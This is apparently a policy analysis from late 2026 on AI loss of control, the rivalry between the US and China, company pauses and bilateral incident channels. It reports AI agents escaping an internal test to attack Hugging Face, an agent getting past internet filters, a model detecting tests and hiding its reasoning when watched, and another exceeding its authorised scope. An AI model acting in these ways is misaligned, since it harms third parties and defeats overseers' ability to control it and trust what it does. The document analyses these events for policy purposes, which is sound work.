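Paul Scharre has described the case that most weakens this argument. He led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and according to TIME he considers his worry about AI accidents a minority view in a security establishment that puts staying ahead first. His *The AGI Moment*, which CNAS published on 21 September 2026, starts from the view that the age of AI has arrived as general-purpose systems approach human-level performance, but that it isn't yet clear what this means.

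In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and focuses on the dangers of AI, Scharre asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. He thought it would feel pressure to speed up too. He compared this to stock markets, where trading programs have caused sudden crashes in less time than a person needs to react. He fears a "flash war" that escalates in the same way, and he thinks people must keep control of warfare because nobody knows how to end a war fought at superhuman speed.

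Suppose 100 unidentified objects approach a warship within a minute. A crew that approves every decision has time to judge six objects and gets 95% right, an average of 5.7 correct decisions. An automatic system judges all 100 and gets 80% right, making 80 correct decisions and 20 mistakes. The captain should prefer the automatic system unless a mistake does nearly four times as much harm as a correct decision does good. Shooting down an airliner or starting a war does far more harm than that, but a captain whose ship may sink in the next minute is in a poor position to weigh it.

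Reliability matters more than speed in work where there is time to check, such as intelligence analysis or logistics, but speed can matter more in a fight where a late answer is useless. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone when prices collapse, but two countries at war have no authority above them to make both slow down, so each would have to trust the other to do it.

### Whether a disaster would hurt the leader most

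A country might lose its lead if its own recklessness causes an AI disaster. Egan and colleagues take their evidence from nuclear power. The United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. They estimate that accidents and pollution from energy production would have killed roughly 5,300 people worldwide in 2024 if all energy had come from nuclear power, and 4.4 million if it had all come from coal.

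If AI follows the pattern in their own account of the nuclear accidents, good American safeguards might not protect American companies from a backlash, because an accident in China could cause it. The containment at Three Mile Island worked and nobody died, but public opinion turned against nuclear power anyway. Chernobyl also damaged the American industry, although it happened in the Soviet Union, in a reactor of a type that American safety standards would never have allowed. The accidents were not the only cause of the industry's decline, since American utilities had begun cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

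The first jet airliner is a better example for their argument. Britain's de Havilland Comet entered service in 1952, years before any American competitor. Two broke up in flight in early 1954, and the authorities grounded the fleet. By the time a redesigned Comet returned in 1958, Boeing was about to launch the 707, and American manufacturers went on to dominate the market. Boeing could also learn from the published investigation. Britain discovered the danger of metal fatigue through its own crashes because it was first, and a leader in AI could discover a new kind of failure the same way.

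Even so, the argument justifies only limited precautions. Suppose an AI disaster would set the United States back ten years, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. The precaution would save an average of 1.2 months of progress a year. If it slowed American companies by more than that each year, it would reduce the lead it was meant to protect. A government would still have good reasons to take it, above all to save lives, but it would be choosing safety over speed.

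Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security firm Gladstone AI, expect that an AI disaster would lead both the United States and China to pause, not only the country responsible. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they describe a month-long power cut, caused by AI, that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They think Trump would then deal directly with Xi Jinping. If both countries stopped, the leader would keep its lead, but Jeremie Harris says nobody yet has the technology to verify that China had stopped.

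The Hugging Face attack was a small test of the idea that an accident sets the leader back. It led to investigations and delayed OpenAI's training by some weeks, but the company released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later. Trump dismissed the need for guardrails in response to the calls for restraint that followed. An accident would probably have to be much worse to affect a country's lead, so the argument is difficult to test in advance.

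### What customers will pay for

Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease examine the companies' incentives in CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), which draws on dozens of interviews with AI companies, investors, safety experts and officials. They expect a company's attention to safety to depend on its customers, and they divide the market into four parts.

| Market | Likely demand for safe and controllable AI |
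|---|---|
| Businesses | Fairly high, since businesses tend to avoid risk |
| Governments | Fairly high, for the same reason |
| Consumers | Uncertain, because buyers often can't judge a product's risks and other people may bear the harm |
| The AI company itself | Hard for outsiders to see, with risks of misuse and misalignment that governments would struggle to manage |

Where demand is high, safety and commercial success go together. A bank that buys an agent to handle payments wants one that stays within its instructions, because the bank loses money when the agent doesn't. Such a customer would refuse a product like GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to the September 2026 Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

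The Pentagon's strategy weakens the argument in the table's second row. Gertz and Kilcrease hope that governments will signal demand for safe AI through what they buy. But the department announced in January that it would accept imperfect alignment to get models sooner, and it then fell out with a supplier that had raised doubts about reliability.

The last row matters most for loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so no customer could have complained about them, and the victim was another company. If a precaution costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%, it saves $20 million on average and is worth buying. But if outsiders would bear three-quarters of the damage, it saves the AI company only $5 million, and a company that considered only its profits would not buy it.

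Gertz and Kilcrease would correct this by requiring companies to tell the government about severe risks in their internal use of models, making clear in law who pays for an AI accident, and encouraging insurance. These measures would make the company in the example bear the whole $1 billion. They work equally well on a Chinese company that sells in the United States, which keeps competition fair there, but have little effect on one that sells elsewhere or supplies its own government.

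Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about what they find. Egan and colleagues report that Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 had attempted whistleblowing, although later tests found the same behaviour in other leading models. Lawyers reportedly advised one frontier developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to liability. Clearer liability could give companies more reason to stay quiet unless the law also protected those that reported problems.

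Gertz and Kilcrease are the most direct of the CNAS analysts about the trade-off. They write that a race with China may push companies to neglect misuse and misalignment, and that pausing American progress until those problems are fully solved could weaken the country against adversaries that don't pause. They want the United States to advance safety, control and its geopolitical position without sacrificing any of them. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't help an official decide which to put first when a model is powerful, useful and not fully under control.

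### The pauses of 2026

Whether caution would set the United States back was mostly a matter of argument until this summer, when the leading companies began to stop work on their own models.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and several weeks of training in higher-risk settings |
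| September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

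The pauses show that a company can stop for weeks and survive, but they are weaker evidence that companies will stop when it matters. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls OpenAI's August pause expensive and admirable. She then points out that testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

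Rodriguez attributes this to competition. Every week that a company waits, a rival can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have let the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Amodei tried to solve the problem on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, since no company can do the rest alone. Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", and *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly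 Calling for Restraint*, reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, lists Google among those who agreed. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

Connor Martin, who wrote that article for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking it. Gertz and Kilcrease want the government to state when AI companies may cooperate on safety. Without such guidance, a company's lawyers might advise against the coordination Amodei wants even if its executives favoured it.

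### A lead measured in months

How much the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier that spring. DeepSeek claimed that the gap was three to six months.

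These estimates are based on when a Chinese model reaches scores that an American model reached earlier, so they depend on the tests used. A Chinese developer that concentrates on well-known benchmarks will look closer than it is. Companies also keep their best models private for a while, so the gap between the laboratories' best models may differ from the gap between the models they sell.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, the highest of the open-weight models in its comparison. The gap of about 12 points shows that the United States still has a clear lead, but it can't easily be converted into the number of months China would need to catch up.

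The two weeks that OpenAI lost in August amount to only about 7% of a seven-month lead. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. But a pause would probably slow them too, because they learn from American models, partly by training on their answers. If half of China's progress depended on advances in American models, China would advance by three months during a six-month pause, and the lead would fall from seven months to four. Nobody knows the real share, and China might respond to a pause by investing more.

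OpenAI's pauses hurt the company but barely affected the United States' lead. Two days after the incident that led to the second pause, Anthropic, another American company, released Opus 5.5, which became the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index while OpenAI waited.

If every American company slowed together, none would lose customers to another, but the country would lose ground to anyone outside the agreement. Amodei's plan would therefore solve the companies' problem but shrink the country's lead unless China slowed too, which explains why he also asked for global cooperation. For the same reason, the pauses so far provide little evidence of how much a national slowdown would reduce that lead.

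A month's lead matters more when AI progresses faster. Fist and colleagues say the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles about every seven months, so a Chinese model seven months behind could handle tasks about half as long as the best American model could. If the doubling time were four months, the American model could handle tasks more than three times as long as the Chinese one could. Someone who expects AI research to speed up should therefore expect a month of delay to set the United States back more later than it would now, and might want to take any pause early.

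### Using the lead to buy time

Fist and colleagues treat the lead partly as time the United States could use to manage the risks. They want to extend it by tightening the limits on China's access to technology, which would also strengthen the US position in negotiations. If automated AI research became dangerous, they would have companies move resources from it to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models.

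This is the most convincing attempt to reconcile the two aims, because it accounts for the drawbacks of slowing down and suggests how to absorb them. It also gives up less than a full stop would, since the companies' staff and computers stay busy. But Fist and colleagues also say that no measure should systematically put more cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage. A country that alone moved its researchers off the most powerful systems would be at that disadvantage, however long its initial lead. A longer lead gives it more time before the disadvantage matters, but someone must decide to use that time, and a government that has spent years widening its lead may be reluctant to give any of it up.

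RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, is itself a serious danger. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can cope with whatever comes. They would not try to win the race or restrict its pace. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that fears about the future could make countries act unpredictably and misread one another.

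If they are right that the first country to build AGI might not win everything, a delay of a few months would be much less worrying. Their strategy gives less guidance on what to do when an American company finds that it can't control its newest model. Resilience would limit the damage, but somebody would still have to decide whether to switch the model off.

Paul Christiano, who led safety work at CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks that decision could come very soon. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He would probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security, rules and risk management they need to stop later, when stopping matters most. This is a minority estimate, and many specialists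 would put the danger far lower, but his argument for slowing down before those safeguards exist doesn't depend on the number.

Christiano also thinks that slowing down could fail because of theft. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) recounts his view that if a company built a very powerful model and delayed its release, there is a good chance that someone would steal the model or the methods behind it. The company would then have given up its advantage for nothing, and a less scrupulous government might run the same model without any safeguards. Racing ahead would not prevent this, because a thief can copy a model on the day the company finishes it. OpenAI was slow to notice even its own agents in July, and a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to stay hidden.

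## Whether loss of control can be separated from rivalry with China

The simplest argument for treating loss of control as a danger in itself is that an AI failure can endanger Americans no matter who built the system. An agent that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou could attack a hospital in Ohio as easily as one that escaped in San Francisco. A foreign government that stole an American model could also lose control of it, and the harm might spread beyond that country.

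The events of summer 2026 support treating loss of control separately from rivalry with China. American AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, and China had no part in the attack. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A longer American lead over China would not have protected Hugging Face or the portal.

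Suppose American laboratories have a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that harms Americans, and Chinese laboratories have a 2% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 3% a year. The United States could cut this to about 2.5% by halving the risk from its own laboratories, without China's cooperation. But even perfect American safeguards would leave the 2% risk from Chinese laboratories. How much of the total risk Washington can reduce alone therefore depends on how much of it comes from American laboratories.

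### Why analysts bring China back in

Some of the reasons for linking loss of control to China are political. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." An analyst who wants officials to read about AI accidents therefore has a reason to mention China. But officials who learned to care about loss of control as part of the contest with China may drop the subject when it gets in the way of winning.

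Competition also affects the risk of losing control of AI, because companies that fear a rival spend less time on safeguards. A country that slows down alone gives up some of its lead.

Chinese developers also publish many of their best models as open weights. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a CNAS report, treats this mainly as a misuse problem, because American defenders can't cut off a hacker who runs a Chinese model on his own computer. They couldn't cut off an escaped agent with its own copy of a Chinese model either.

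People who believe most strongly in the AGI race with China have a further reason to worry about loss of control. If AGI could defeat a superpower's armed forces, as they expect, then an AGI that escaped control could defeat the country that built it, so they can't consistently dismiss it as harmless.

Analysts disagree about whether the race increases the danger. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND think it does. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned jointly with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could enhance strategic stability. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses a proposal for states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. The proposal rests partly on the claim that a rival's loss of control would threaten everyone's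 survival.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy in a State Department technology office before joining CNAS, accepts that uncontrolled autonomous behaviour may not be unique to Chinese systems. He leaves that problem to other researchers and concentrates on what he considers the most significant risks of Chinese AI, those that come from rule by the Chinese Communist Party, such as censorship, espionage and foreign dependence on Chinese technology. He therefore separates loss of control from the rivalry, but he strongly objects when some safety researchers conclude from this that the United States should cooperate with Beijing on shared risks. He calls that position "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power.

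### Whether a catastrophe is likelier to start in China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS connected loss of control to rivalry with China differently in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023). They begin with Chernobyl. Few people early in the Cold War would have guessed that its worst nuclear disaster would happen at an obscure power station, and the arms race drew attention away from that kind of danger. A flawed reactor design and a series of operator errors caused the accident, which the Soviet authorities then mishandled. The reactor released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb.

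Drexel and Kelley expect China's desire for rapid progress to invite disaster again. They argue that haste makes an accident more likely and that an authoritarian government makes the accident worse by hiding it.

Recent Chinese history gives some support to both. In 2011, after the government had quickly expanded the high-speed rail network, two trains collided near Wenzhou and killed 40 people. Workers buried part of the wreckage at the site within days, which caused a public outcry. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. Neither case involved AI, but the officials who would handle an AI accident work under the same system.

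Remler reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek-R1 also refused harmful requests about hacking less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The refusal rates concern misuse, but the result for agents is closer to loss of control because an agent that obeys instructions planted by a stranger has stopped obeying its operator.

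Most of the companies that disclosed AI escapes in 2026, however, were American, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the main Chinese case. This may reflect differences in disclosure more than in safety, since OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own failures, while Chinese developers are opaque and Western researchers have examined them less.

American laboratories also do more of the dangerous work, because their models are more capable and they have far more computing power to run agents. Remler cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American computing capacity would be more than ten times China's if the United States exported no advanced chips. If accidents rose in proportion to computing power, Chinese developers would then cause as many as American ones only if they had more than ten times as many accidents per unit of computing. The most advanced models may also fail in ways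 that weaker ones can't, so the leading country would be the likelier source of a new kind of accident.

Since 2023, China has also introduced national rules that have no federal equivalent in the United States. Developers must register public-facing AI products with the Cyberspace Administration of China, supply documentation and pass a security assessment before release. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

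Remler reads these rules as political control. The assessments check that models reflect "socialist core values", and the 2025 framework counts challenges to the existing social order among its safety risks. He is probably right about the main purpose, but a government that can inspect a model for forbidden opinions can also inspect it for dangerous abilities, and it can order the company to stop. The Communist Party also has its own reasons to fear an AI system that nobody controls, since it tolerates no independent centre of power.

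However, the rules cover only products for the public, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. A Chinese laboratory could have the same accident without breaking any registration rule. The rules also require companies to inform the state, but the state could still conceal what it learned. Overall, the evidence supports Drexel and Kelley's warning about concealment much better than it supports the claim that an AI catastrophe is more likely to start in China.

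### Loss of control as a way to lose power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific Security Program, treats loss of control as part of the rivalry between the United States and China. It came out on 27 August 2026, a day after the detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without predicting whether it will arrive, and asks how it would affect competition between the two countries.

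He proposes five mechanisms. AGI could raise a country's economic growth and productive capacity, consolidate its influence over the global information environment, and give armed forces new capabilities. The fourth is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and the fifth is the political effects that would follow from AGI.

Stokes is cautious about how much power AGI would bring. To gain wealth and influence from it, a country would have to use it for specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which he thinks could sometimes prove unworkable. Horowitz and Kahn are similarly cautious, but Stokes takes the possibility of AGI more seriously.

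Loss of control fits awkwardly in the list. Like faster growth or better weapons, it could shift power from one country to the other if it harmed only the country responsible. A Chinese system that wrecked China's own power grid, for example, would leave the United States relatively stronger. But agents that spread across borders could weaken both countries, and an official who asked only which side had gained would miss most of the harm.

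Stokes divides the choices facing the two governments into four phases. Loss of control would create a different problem in each.

| Phase | What loss of control could add |
|---|---|
| Both countries are pursuing AGI | Each may neglect safeguards to get there first, but they can still compare tests and agree on warnings |
| One country is on the cusp of AGI | The leader may hide a fault for fear that the other will intervene |
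| One country has AGI and the other does not | The country without it depends on safeguards it can't inspect |
| Both countries have AGI | A failure in one country's systems could look like an attack and provoke the other's |

As Stokes says, the phases might blur together because AGI may not arrive at a clear, observable moment. Washington might then think it was in the first phase while Beijing thought the United States had reached the third, and each would find the other's behaviour hard to explain.

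It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Stokes examines Chinese policy through four lenses and finds a messy mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Some Chinese companies are. Remler notes that DeepSeek's chief executive presents the company as a laboratory dedicated to AGI, and that Moonshot and Zhipu have a similar vision. An American company that cites China's race for AGI as its reason to hurry is probably exaggerating, at least about the government.

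Stokes advises policymakers to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination rather than try to resolve it by choosing unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation. His nine recommendations lean towards competition. He wants the government to keep American technology from aiding Chinese AI, counter the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries an alternative. He also wants it to balance near-term and long-term AI investments and cushion AGI's effects on society. One recommendation is clearly about coordination, calling for diplomatic channels with allies and China on AI, including AGI. Another calls for a technical system to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models, which could serve either competition or coordination.

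### Whether stealing AGI fits with coordination

Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and that it hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. His options for intervention include military strikes on data centres. He thinks China's alleged theft of American technology would justify taking Chinese AGI, although he concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not organised themselves to steal technology.

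Countries can spy on each other and still negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. Spy satellites even helped, because they let each side count the other's missiles. Stokes also proposes only preparing for theft, in case China gets ahead. A government that ruled this out might stay behind permanently.

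Stealing models is much harder to reconcile with cooperation on loss of control. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a very capable model for a week, Beijing could not warn Washington without revealing that the model exists and that the laboratory's security is poor. If American agencies were waiting to steal such a model, or to attack the data centre that ran it, they would learn from the warning where to look. Beijing would be safer saying nothing, and American officials would hide their own failures for the same reason.

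A stolen model could also be dangerous to the country that stole it. American engineers would have its parameters without knowing how its developers had trained it or what flaws they had found. The launcher model that scored 98% in peacetime tests would have looked excellent to a spy. Studying a stolen model in isolation would be less risky than deploying it, but a country that had just fallen behind would be under pressure to use it.

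The recommendations could coexist if the government kept them separate, so that nobody planning thefts or strikes could use information from the incident channel. China would have no way to confirm that separation.

### What CSIS means by restraint

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for reducing the rivalry itself in *AI and Grand Strategy: The Case for Restraint*, which CSIS published on 28 January 2026. They use "restraint" in its foreign policy sense of making fewer military commitments abroad and relying more on trade and diplomacy, not in the sense of slowing down AI.

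Their case rests on the security the United States already has. They don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, because nuclear weapons deter an attack on American territory. In their view, a gap in AI would matter only if it were large enough to undermine American security. They therefore want the government to spend less on deterring wars around the world and more on computing power, data and energy at home, and to rely on friendly countries for chips and minerals.

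Loss of control is not one of their reasons. They mention Stuart Russell's view that the important question is whether AI systems stay aligned with human preferences, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear that competition without global governance increases existential risks, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's preference for open, decentralised research, but they don't choose among them. They want a more permissive domestic policy so that American technology companies can keep growing.

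Restraint could still help indirectly. If China's progress doesn't threaten American survival, the strongest argument against caution is much weaker, and a company could spend six more months on a model without endangering the country. Lonergan and Jensen don't draw this conclusion.

Their reasoning also has a gap on loss of control, because nuclear deterrence works against governments but would not stop an escaped agent or a fault that passes from one model to the next. They also expect AI to replace many soldiers and analysts, which would save money but give a misaligned system more tasks and leave fewer people to notice a problem.

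In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) worry that rivals might take extreme preventive action against the United States if they thought its AI would threaten their survival. They suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use AI that way. This proposal is also about rivalry, but a country that felt less threatened might be more willing to admit that one of its AI systems had failed.

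### Talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have meanwhile held talks on AI under two American presidents.

| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials exchanged views and announced no agreement |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi agreed that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between governments on AI |
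| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agreed on further talks and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed, according to the US treasury secretary, that people should take part in military decisions that use AI |

At the Geneva talks, American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. Loss of control was not prominent in the public accounts, and the two sides did not announce a second round.

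The Biden–Xi statement six months later was narrow, but it addressed the most dangerous AI accident analysts had described, in which software misreads a warning and starts a nuclear war. It didn't say how each side would keep people in control, and it left out conventional weapons. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

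The Beijing summit of May 2026 revived the talks, mainly because of concern about misuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers might use it. Keeping models from terrorists and criminals was an easy place to start because neither government had to admit to a failure of its own.

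By September the agenda had widened. Bessent said before the Washington summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks including uncontrolled agents, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports. The summer's escapes probably explain the change, which suggests an accident can lead rivals to discuss loss of control even while they compete. The outcome also slightly exceeded the expectations of Stokes, who had said the best result would be for both sides to call the talks constructive.

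The White House named the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Beijing said that it respected the American wording but did not clearly adopt it. The White House document did not say who would run the incident channel or which incidents would trigger it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the document gave no starting date and did not specify what each side would have to disclose.

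In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

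Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures but did not cancel the meeting. In this case, at least, the two governments kept their dispute over chips from ending their talks about safety.

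Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would go well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024, but "major" is vague and the evidence for the agreement is largely Bessent's own account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two sides had yet to settle the details of the incident channel.

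Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. According to VOA, his explanation is that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

### What each side could verify

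A promise about AI is useful mainly if the other side can tell whether it was kept. That would be possible for very little of what the United States and China have discussed.

| Promise | What the other side could check | What it couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in control of nuclear launches | Procedures that officials choose to show | Whether the software can launch without a human order |
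| Keep AI from taking major military actions alone | Published doctrine, and perhaps how exercises work | What commanders would switch on in a war |
| Warn of serious AI incidents | Whether a reported attack reached its own networks | Whether its rival hid an accident at home |
| Share testing methods | Whether the methods work on models it can obtain | Whether its rival uses them on unreleased models |
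| Slow down training, if they ever agreed to | The size and power supply of large data centres | What the computers are doing |

The two countries would not have equal access to each other's models. CAISI can download China's open-weight models and test them thoroughly, as it has done with DeepSeek's. Chinese testers can't download the leading American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. In both countries, outsiders can't test a model that its developer hasn't released, and the Hugging Face attack came mainly from an unreleased model.

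Incident warnings are the most promising item, because a country can check some of them for itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings, but far more of them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would treat accidents during AI research separately from deliberate attacks, and thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

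A government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo points out that each country would first need rules requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing during the break-in, because OpenAI noticed nothing until it was over. Chinese investigators would have traced an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents to an American company's computers, with no explanation.

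The channel would have been valuable at that point, because an American official could have told Beijing that the incident was an accident. Beijing might not have believed this, since a government that had carried out a deliberate cyberattack would also have good reason to blame a runaway agent. To be convincing, the official would have needed to hand over evidence such as the agents' logs, which might have revealed how the company's models work and where its security is weak. Triolo expects the channel to last only if the two sides can protect this kind of sensitive information.

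Chernobyl is a more hopeful precedent than Drexel and Kelley's use of it suggests. Two days after the explosion, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. Five months later, governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others when a nuclear accident could spread radiation across a border. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined the convention, which didn't require them to trust one another about weapons or reveal every fault at home.

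A similar rule for AI could require a warning whenever an agent might have reached computers in another country. But unlike radiation, which sets off instruments everywhere, an agent can go undetected in a foreign network for months, so the rule would work best for agents that somebody had already noticed.

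## What the analysts asked of government and what it has done

American officials can warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent only if the company that lost control of it has told the U.S. government. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan complained in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), written six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, that policymakers often learn of serious incidents only when companies choose to disclose them. They want companies to be required to report such incidents.

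Most of the other detailed proposals also come from CNAS. IST has left practical measures to later publications, and CSIS's analysts concentrate on how agencies classify the agents they buy. The Federation of American Scientists held workshops that more than 300 people attended, and *Converging Risks* offers officials menus of policy options. These menus are hard to compare with what government did, because an agency could follow one by choosing a single option.

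The table lists the main proposals alongside the government's actions up to early December 2026. In the table, "defence act" means the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, and "the Force" means the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in October.

| Instrument | Proposal | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation at CAISI | Egan and colleagues: make it the lead agency and fund it properly | CAISI tests frontier models on about $10 million a year |
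| Testing before purchase | Withers and colleagues: assume that the model may be working against its operators | The defence act requires test standards at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies |
| Buying from more than one developer | Withers and colleagues: at least two for sensitive uses | The administration broke with Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Alignment research | Withers and colleagues: federal money for topics that companies neglect | The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended such investment |
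| Incident reporting | Scanlon and Egan: compulsory, including for unreleased models | A House bill, and a review by the Force |
| Emergency plans | Drexel and Withers: prepare for AI catastrophes abroad. Hayum: prepare for prevention to fail | The Force will recommend ways to improve the federal response |
| Surge hiring | Withers and colleagues: clear outside experts in advance | The head of the federal personnel office helps to lead the Force |
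| Limits on open-weight release | Hayum: lead an international effort | The Action Plan encourages open-weight models |
| Liability | Hayum: make those who release sovereign agents pay for the harm | The Force's chairman thinks existing law is enough |

### Tests that don't depend on the model's honesty

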